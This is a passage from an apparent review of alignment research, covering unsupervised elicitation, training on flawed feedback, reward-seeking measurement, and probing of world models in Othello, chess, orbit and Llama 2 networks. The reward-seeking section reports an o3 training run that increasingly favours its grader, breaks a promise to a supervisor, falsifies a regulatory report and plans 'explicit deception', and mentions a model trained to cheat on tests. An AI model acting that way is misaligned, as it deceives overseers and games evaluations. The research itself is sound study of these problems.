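Shrivastava and colleagues also found problems with the original experiments. On TruthfulQA, the rule for removing contradictions grouped answers by whether their correct labels matched, so a model that identified one false answer in a group could label the others correctly without evaluating them. They also could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even after confirming the settings with its authors. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

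With around 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size. They attribute the difference to large training runs teaching the model new things, which elicitation cannot do.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically when such methods should work. It treats the most coherent behaviour as the one with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model has learned. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates well the process that produces the correct answers.

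This is another version of Christiano's bet on simplicity, and it is again vulnerable to widespread human beliefs. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, one method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. Liberal answers predict one another very well, and the method was the same kind of feedback loop that Shrivastava and colleagues had found to be responsible for most of ICM's performance.

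### Describing a better evaluator

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, a method for training on feedback that is expected to be flawed. Each training prompt describes whoever is judging the answer, including the flaws in their judgment. After training, developers describe an ideal judge instead and hope the model has learned what such a judge would want. The method therefore relies on different existing knowledge, the model's concept of good evaluation.

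One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition was correct. The reward depended on how suggestible the judge was, a number s that ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

| | Model replies "correct" | Model replies "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | the larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| User is wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, agreeing with a wrong answer is rewarded more than honesty. If the values of s are evenly spread, their average is 1, so a model that isn't given s gets the same average reward for always agreeing as for being honest. Models trained without the description were indeed right only 51.5% of the time. Models trained with it averaged 73.8% when told that the judge was not suggestible at all, but only six of the nine training runs worked, and the other three stayed sycophantic. About half of the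 training range already rewarded honesty, so the models had to extend a pattern from training rather than generalize to an entirely new kind of judge.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without the labels. Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused more often. So the labels reduced the damage from the biased data, but skipping that data would have been better. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept.

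### Models that side with the grader

All of these methods assume that training will connect a model's answers to the knowledge it already contains. Much of the training of developers' strongest models is now reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever a grader scores highly. A model could therefore learn to work out what will score highly and do that. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

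Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Simply telling the model that the grader has some strange preference doesn't work well either, since capable models may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure is

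gap = (rate of the style when the grader wants it) − (rate when the other party wants it).

The reversal matters because in early tests that gave only one party's preference, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing, so nobody could tell whom they were trying to please.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little.

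A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

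The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

These results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The fine-tuning could also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But the method passed a reasonable check on models with known habits. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on programming tests. In one of the style comparisons, the cheating version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

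### Whether this is the human simulator

Like ARC's human simulator, the late o3 model tracks its evaluator. Friedl and colleagues proved that training could produce such a model, and Højmark and colleagues showed a real training run moving toward one.

The behavior Højmark and colleagues studied is still not quite that of the human simulator, which says the diamond is safe because people looking at the video would think so. They changed what the model thought the grader wanted, but not what the grader could see. To test for a human simulator, researchers would need a case where the model knows more than its grader and the grader is fooled.

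The model also seems to have known what it was doing. In one transcript, described in the paper as cherry-picked, the late model plans to make the promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception". That fits the claim that the knowledge is present. But the alignment plan also required training to tie the model's behaviour to that knowledge, and this part failed because reinforcement learning had tied the behaviour to something else the model knew about, its grader.

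Defenders of honesty training can fairly reply that nobody had trained these versions of o3 to be honest, so the experiment doesn't show that honesty training fails. The 9% is mildly encouraging, because a model that believed its grader rewarded honesty mostly kept its word. However, gpt-oss-120b, a finished model that OpenAI had released, also tended to follow the grader's preferences, at least on questions of coding style. Højmark and colleagues worry that honesty training would only teach a reward-seeker where honesty is rewarded. They point to an earlier study in which training against scheming generalised worse when the model was more aware of being graded.

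Evaluation-conditioned training could make use of the problem that a model cares about its evaluator, since such a model should respond to a description of a better evaluator. But the model has to believe the description. Højmark and colleagues left grader preferences out of the prompt because capable models may not take them at face value. Harris and colleagues train their models to rely on such descriptions, but they tested this only on small models and simple tasks.

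Another answer is to draw out the knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. ICM works on pretrained models, which have not yet been trained against a grader, so its labels should be free of this problem. The assistant that Wen and colleagues built from those labels could still have the problem, because they trained it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning against a reward model. They then evaluated it with a second reward model, which could also give high scores to an assistant that had learned to produce whatever graders reward.

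## Whether sequence models learn a game's state or a collection of rules

All three alignment plans assume that a network trained on prediction comes to represent the situation behind its data. The most detailed evidence for this comes from board games, where researchers can compare a network's internal board with the real one. People have used this evidence to support three claims:

- *The state is decodable.* A simple probe can recover the board from the activations.
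- *The state is used.* The network's predicted moves depend on its record of the board.
- *The rules are represented.* The network has a general procedure for how the board changes and which moves are legal, and not just a large collection of shortcuts for particular cases.

A network could represent the board accurately without using that representation to choose its moves. Eliciting a model's knowledge requires a state that can be decoded and that the model uses. A network could also use a board that it computes through thousands of shortcuts. That board may be wrong in unfamiliar positions, and then even a perfect translation of it would mislead an overseer.

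### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only where each disc was placed, so a reader has to work out all the colour changes to know the current board.

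Li and colleagues generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random and trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. The network received each square as an arbitrary token, with no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on at most about 140,000 championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%.

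The network could not simply have memorised whole games. Black has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network on data that left out every game beginning with one of them, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen. This result does not rule out shortcuts that work in most positions.

### Why black and white hid the board

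Li and colleagues trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The best linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 25% of the time on the random one. So the trained network had computed something about the board, apparently in a non-linear form.

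Nanda's switch from the categories "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" removed the need for non-linear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports 99.6% accuracy for linear probes with the new categories, compared with about 75% with the old ones.

To see why, suppose the activations contain two numbers for one occupied square. The first, a, is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, b, is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

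| Player to move | Disc on the square | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| White | black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | white | −1 | +1 |
| White | white | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and b is 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read a. A linear probe for "black" needs weights that make w₁a + w₂b + c positive for both combinations of a and b that make the disc black, and negative for both that make it white. Adding the two expressions for black gives 2c, so c must be positive, but adding the two for white also gives 2c, so c must be negative, and no weights can satisfy both conditions. The disc is black exactly when a × b = 1, and a linear probe cannot multiply its inputs, while a probe with a hidden layer can. Li and colleagues' non-linear probe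 was therefore doing part of the computation itself.

Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as "linear" depends partly on which quantity the researcher considers natural. If a network that predicts gravity stored the square of the distance between two bodies, a researcher looking for distance would call the representation non-linear, while one who started from Newton's formula, which uses the square, would call it linear.

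### How much of the score the moves already explain

Even 99.6% is hard to interpret without knowing what a probe could get from the moves alone. A square is occupied if somebody has played there, and its disc often still has the colour it started with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs already makes possible, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network received. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

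U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg computed the floor for Othello with classifiers that receive a record of who placed each disc but do not compute which discs changed colour. They were 80% accurate for black, white and empty, and 81% accurate for the categories based on whose turn it is. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board.

The linear black-or-white probe scored 74%, worse than the 80% from a classifier that ignores the main rule of the game, so its share of the headroom is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. A non-linear probe recovered 45% of the headroom, and the linear "mine or yours" probe recovered 92%. The 92% result is the best evidence that the board is decodable, because a linear probe can score that well only if the activations already include the effect of the colour changes. A floor that accounted for some of the colour changes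 would make the share smaller, but the gap between 81% and 99% is large.

Some other results hold up less well under the same method. One study reported that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. Garg's baseline, a classifier that only counted short strings of text in the conversation, reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probe scores can't show whether the chatbot represented them.

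A probe's score can also fall while the network still represents about the same share of the available information. In a statistical task where Garg could calculate both reference points exactly, a shift to unfamiliar data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40. But the new data contained less information, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47, so the share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%.

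### Seven other language models

The probing results above come mostly from one small network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to about 3–6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary language often made the models worse at the game.

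Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a mapping that would turn one model's activations into another's. For some pairs of models, the mapped activations were very similar to the other model's, with a cosine similarity of up to 97.2%. They consider this stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes provided.

The evidence looks weaker than that, because the comparison used versions trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those versions chose illegal moves about 24 to 38% of the time. Two models can be similar and still play this badly, so their similarity does not show that either represents the board accurately. The low error rates after full training are better evidence that the result isn't specific to one design.

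### Editing the board

Li and colleagues' edits to single squares tested whether the network uses its board. For each edit, they chose a new state for one square and adjusted the activations x in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc from information the edit had not touched. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer.

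They then took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These boards are the more convincing test, because the network cannot have learned its responses to them from examples.

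Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02. A step-by-step search might change the probe's reading but affect the output by some other route, which is less likely when adding a fixed direction.

However, the network's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, because each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Edits to the board representation still worked then, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network seems to combine this representation with other methods.

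In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant of Othello, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may move next to any of their own discs. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in this variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant itself. The network represented the board in the same way for both games.

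Another pair was ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games had a similarity of only 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. When Chawla and colleagues applied a rotation to the activations partway through an ordinary game, the network then predicted the right moves for the scrambled one. The format in which the network represents the board therefore doesn't depend on particular tokens.

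### Chess networks and a board that may not matter

Results from chess are much less favourable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) defines a network as sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves a legal continuation, so one illegal move after such a sequence is enough to show that a network isn't sound.

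Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training objectives. The networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98% of ordinary test positions. They then had a program play White against each network. On every turn, the program picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the 24 networks was sound. The program forced an illegal move in 97.2% of games against a network trained in the standard way on 10 million random games. Even an opponent that moved at random did so in 67.3%. The program succeeded in under 40% of games against a network trained on 16 million human games, but this rose to 86% when the games started with 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the longest in their training data, although the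 length of a game doesn't affect how the pieces move.

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the networks used the boards that linear probes found in them. One attack chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on that board, the attack should have produced many illegal moves. Against the standard network trained on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded 54.1% of the time, less often than random play did.

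When this attack succeeded, the probe's board usually still ruled out the illegal move that the network made. For networks trained on the largest collections, the move would have been legal on the probe's board in only 2 to 19% of cases. The changes to the activations that most affected the probe were also almost at right angles to those that most affected the predicted move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed boards have no causal role in most of the models.

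The chess result conflicts with the Othello results less than it seems to, because the chess probes read only the last layer. By then, a representation of the board in the middle layers may already have determined the move, and any trace left in the last layer would have no further effect. Li and colleagues started their edits in the middle of the network, where later layers could still use the edited board. Editing the middle layers of the chess networks would be a fairer comparison. The chess result is still a warning to overseers that an accurate probe may be reading a copy of the information that the model no longer uses.

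### A bag of heuristics

The case against general rules starts with a 2024 study of the Othello network's neurons. Researchers tried to work out how the network computes the board and turns it into legal moves. They found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write the rule about trapping discs once and apply it everywhere.

One of these rules is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. In those cases, the network reaches the right answer only after later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

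There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that make some move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these arrangements almost perfectly, firing when any one of them is on the board and rarely otherwise. Neurons in three layers covered about 75% of the arrangements. The researchers' best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", although they could not rule out a concise algorithm working alongside it.

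Evidence that the network uses heuristics doesn't count against it representing the board, since a neuron that detects an arrangement of discs depends on information about where the discs are. The network seems to use these heuristics both to build its representation of the board and to work out legal moves from it.

One reply is that a correct algorithm might look like a collection of rules in a transformer. The network has eight layers and may have to process 59 moves, so it can't update the board one move at a time. It also can't start from the finished board at the previous move, because by the layer where that board becomes available, the current board has to be nearly finished too. The network therefore has to work out many things at once from partial results.

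Ordinary programs also look less orderly when they run. A short loop that checks every square runs as a long series of local checks, and if separate neurons made all those checks at once, nobody would see the loop. The local rules should therefore be judged by whether together they behave like the general one, including in positions unlike those in training. The chess networks failed that test. The Othello network trained on random games does well on ordinary positions, but nobody in these studies attacked it with a program comparable to the one used against the chess networks.

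### Whether the board carries over to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the network's behaviour without looking inside it. They reasoned that a network which represents the board should easily learn new tasks that depend only on the board. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of these labels, and examined its answers on other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels and called the method an inductive bias probe.

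Let x and x′ be two sequences of moves, φ(x) the board after x, and m(x) the network's answer after the extra training. The two measures are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer whenever two sequences lead to the same board. D-IB is high if the network tends to give different answers for different boards. A network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so a good result requires both to be high.

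The table gives the Othello results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Before" means the network started the new tasks with random weights, and "after" means it had first learned to predict Othello moves.

| Network | R-IB before | R-IB after | D-IB before | D-IB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
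| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Training on Othello made all five designs worse at telling different boards apart. Every design except the transformer got better at treating identical boards alike.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained the networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but still implied the right legal moves. This makes sense, since the original training rewarded the networks only for predicting moves.

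The method has an advantage over ordinary probes because it gives the same result whether a network stores discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours". But random labels make the test severe, because the network must base its answer on the exact state of all 64 squares to tell apart two boards that differ by one disc. A network that stores each square separately might more naturally learn a rule about a few squares and give similar boards the same answer. A low D-IB is therefore weak evidence against an internal board. The transformer's R-IB is harder to explain this way, because a network that answered from an accurate board alone would treat identical boards alike whatever rule it had learned. The network may store the board, as the probes indicate, but not rely on it when learning something new.

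The training games matter too. As Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics*, Vafa and others reported in 2024 that a network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of the resulting games invalid. A network trained on random games did not have these problems. But people choose what to write, which makes human writing more like championship games, so the result from random games may be less relevant to language models.

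### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. Either account predicts where a planet will go, but Newton's also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems to see which kind of understanding it would acquire. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

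They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same program recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

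That comparison isn't entirely fair, because a planet's mass has very little effect on its own path. A network given only positions may have had almost no way to infer that mass, which the formula needs. In Garg's terms, the ceiling may have been well below 1. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

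In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens and only partly learned which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to teach the network to cope with its own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received as input.

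Newton's law requires only two. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position and a is the acceleration that the force produces. With two positions visible, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse less well, at about 0.9. With 100 positions visible the results reversed, at about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

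So a transformer can learn to represent forces, but only with the right restriction. The network that saw more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, which means that training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's version. Liu and colleagues also used an easier setting, in which the sun's pull followed the same formula in every orbit, so the network never had to infer a mass. Their evidence comes from probes, and Vafa and colleagues' test would be needed to show whether the two-position network applies forces to new tasks.

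The orbits are another small case of ontology mismatch for ELK, because a researcher who looks only for forces would miss what the long-context network represents best.

### Evidence about the rules themselves

Few experiments have looked for rules directly. Cao and colleagues divided illegal Othello moves into three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves legal only for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and tell the three kinds apart.

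A network trained to predict legal moves is bound to contain information about legality, so the distinction between kinds of violation is the more interesting result. It doesn't show that the network applies a general rule, since a collection of heuristics could produce the same information. Cao and colleagues leave the question of causes to later work.

They also tried to detect violations without labels, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. It worked best for moves that trapped no discs, at 0.76, and worst for moves on occupied squares, at 0.60. A sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 0.75, which is too low for reliable detection.

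MetaOthello comes closer to intervening on the rules. Some openings are legal in two games but lead to different boards, so the network has to allow for both. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is being played. When they steered it, the network applied the other game's rules to the same opening, while a matched control edit did not have this effect. This shows that the network uses its representation of which rules apply, but each set of rules could still be a bag of heuristics, with the mechanism switching between them.

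A more decisive experiment would be to train the Othello network further on games in which trapped discs disappear, using examples from only one corner of the board. If the network has a general procedure for trapping, the change should spread to the other corners, but if it has separate rules for separate squares, its behaviour there should mostly stay the same.

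## Whether large language models hold maps and timelines that they use

The Othello networks trained on a single game, in which the moves completely determine the board. Ordinary text has no equivalent known state that researchers could compare with a model's activations. Geography and history come closest to providing one, because cities have known coordinates and historical figures have known years of death. In October 2023, two researchers at MIT tried to extract these coordinates and years from Llama 2, Meta's family of language models.

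### A map in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names, three of places and three of people, works or events with dates. They ran each name through models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at its last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights:

Ŵ = the W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

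where each row of A holds the activations for one name, Y holds the true coordinates or dates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe needs the penalty because it has thousands of weights for each number it predicts and could otherwise fit accidents of the training names.

The table gives R² for names left out of the probe's training data. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions account for.

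| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
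| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Probes were more accurate on larger models for every dataset, and non-linear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Accuracy rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made little difference to accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. Probes mostly worked on kinds of entity left out of their training, such as landmarks for probes trained on cities.

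### How a probe could supply the map itself

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model could produce these scores without representing any geography. Suppose it has a separate direction u_c for each country c, all at right angles and of length 1, and that the activations h for a place contain only the direction for its country. A probe with the weights

w = Σ_c latitude(c) × u_c

then gives w·h = latitude(c). For Lyon it outputs about 46 degrees, the average for France. The model has stored only that Lyon is in France, and the number 46 came from the probe's training labels.

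In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that a predictor could reach an R² of about 0.96, higher than the real probes, if it were given only each place's country and output that country's average coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time. If the model had only a direction for "in France", a probe that had never seen a French place would have no weight for that direction and no idea where to put Lyon. They measured the share of all predictions that were closer to the right answer than the prediction for the place itself, so 0 is best and 0.5 is chance. The 70B model's errors were:

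| Left out | Error when included | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| A US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| A New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| A century of deaths | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| A decade of releases | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| A year of headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for countries more than doubled but stayed well below chance. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents relative positions and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They accepted that features for broader categories could produce the same result. A "Slavic-speaking" feature, for instance, would let a probe place Poland near its neighbours even if it had not been trained on any Polish towns. The probes generalised better to missing centuries,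 but this was an easier test because they could usually interpolate between the centuries on either side.

Another safeguard is to give the probe too few labels to learn a map from. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) took a few early and a few late texts, subtracted one group's vectors from the other's, and ranked the remaining texts along the resulting line. This put presidential speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate order. But each vector summarised a whole speech, and speeches mention the events and concerns of their time, so the order could come from the vocabulary alone.

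### What word associations already contain

Barenholtz measured how much vocabulary can explain by repeating the Llama 2 experiment with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which separate the associations of a particular Springfield from those of the word "Springfield". The table covers only names that have an article vector.

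| Representation | R², latitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Garg's formula puts Llama 2 about 48% of the way from the article vectors' score to a perfect score for latitude, and 10% of the way for year of death. The 10% is within the margin of error. The article vectors have an advantage, though, because each is already matched to the right entity and they were learned from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names.

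Barenholtz found that most of Llama 2's advantage over word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. No representation meaningfully ordered deaths within a century, which is strong evidence against a detailed timeline, at least for historical figures in the 7B model. The evidence for a map is stronger. After Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore seems to represent some geographic detail within countries that these word vectors don't contain.

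He also left out whole continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the continent's average position. This is weaker evidence against an internal map than it seems, because R² penalises errors in absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark had already concluded that the probes memorise absolute position, so a model that represents relative positions well could also fail this test.

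### Whether anything depends on the coordinates

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In the discussion, they more cautiously conjectured, but did not show, that the representations belong to a fuller causal model used for inference. In the published version, they wrote of "the basic ingredients of a world model".

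The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that a correlation with location is no substitute for a map. He noted that the extracted map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic, and that researchers had inferred rough geography from word statistics as early as 2009. He also quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who proposed asking the model how far one of the cities in the ocean is from a correctly placed one. If the model used its map, the answer should be wrong in a predictable way. Davis bet at very long odds that the answer would not be wrong in that way.

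Davis was right to ask for a test of whether the model uses its map, but in his version the probe may have misplaced the city when it converted the model's positions into degrees. The model could then give the right distance by using an accurate map.

Gurnee and Tegmark had some evidence that Llama 2 uses its representations of space and time. They found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and whose activity tracked location or date across different kinds of entity. They held one neuron that tracked dates at different values while the 7B model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. In all three cases, this alone could change the decade the model predicted.

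Switching neurons off gave less clear results. Switching off one space neuron made the model worse at predicting climate types, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". But switching off the time neuron from the sentence experiment mostly affected words in titles, and only two of the ten worst-affected words were parts of years. That neuron may respond to an era of popular culture as much as to a date.

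Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the representation of a city's location inside GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and prompted the model to name the city's country. Shifting the activations so that a probe's estimate moved towards the city's true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Shifting them the other way lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

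Chen and colleagues thought the model was already performing near its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. However, a large push to the activations in any damaging direction might also ruin the answer. They checked that random noise did no harm, but only in a separate experiment, where a classifier they had trained read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. In their most specific edit, also part of that experiment, they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not by enough to change the answer. In the Othello network, similar edits nearly always produced the moves that fitted the new board.

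Other work has studied positions described in the prompt. In June 2025 researchers reported a linear subspace (a small set of directions) that represents where objects are in three-dimensional space. They could change the represented positions by editing the subspace, and they found evidence that the model's predictions depended on it. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) copied activations from "located near the city of" into sentences such as "located two hundred miles from the city of". They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and 249 British place names. The copied activations had the strongest effect at the end of the number, and a weaker, more diffuse effect at "miles from". These preliminary results show the model using a stated distance, which it could do without storing where any of the places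 are.

### Maps built up within a prompt

Tokyo appears many times in a model's training data, so the model could have memorised both the city's location and the answers to most questions about it. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a map and conveying it only through the prompt. They assign unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and list the words in the order of a random walk, so that each word's square is next to the previous word's. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues found that, as such a list gets longer, words from neighbouring squares come to have similar activations.

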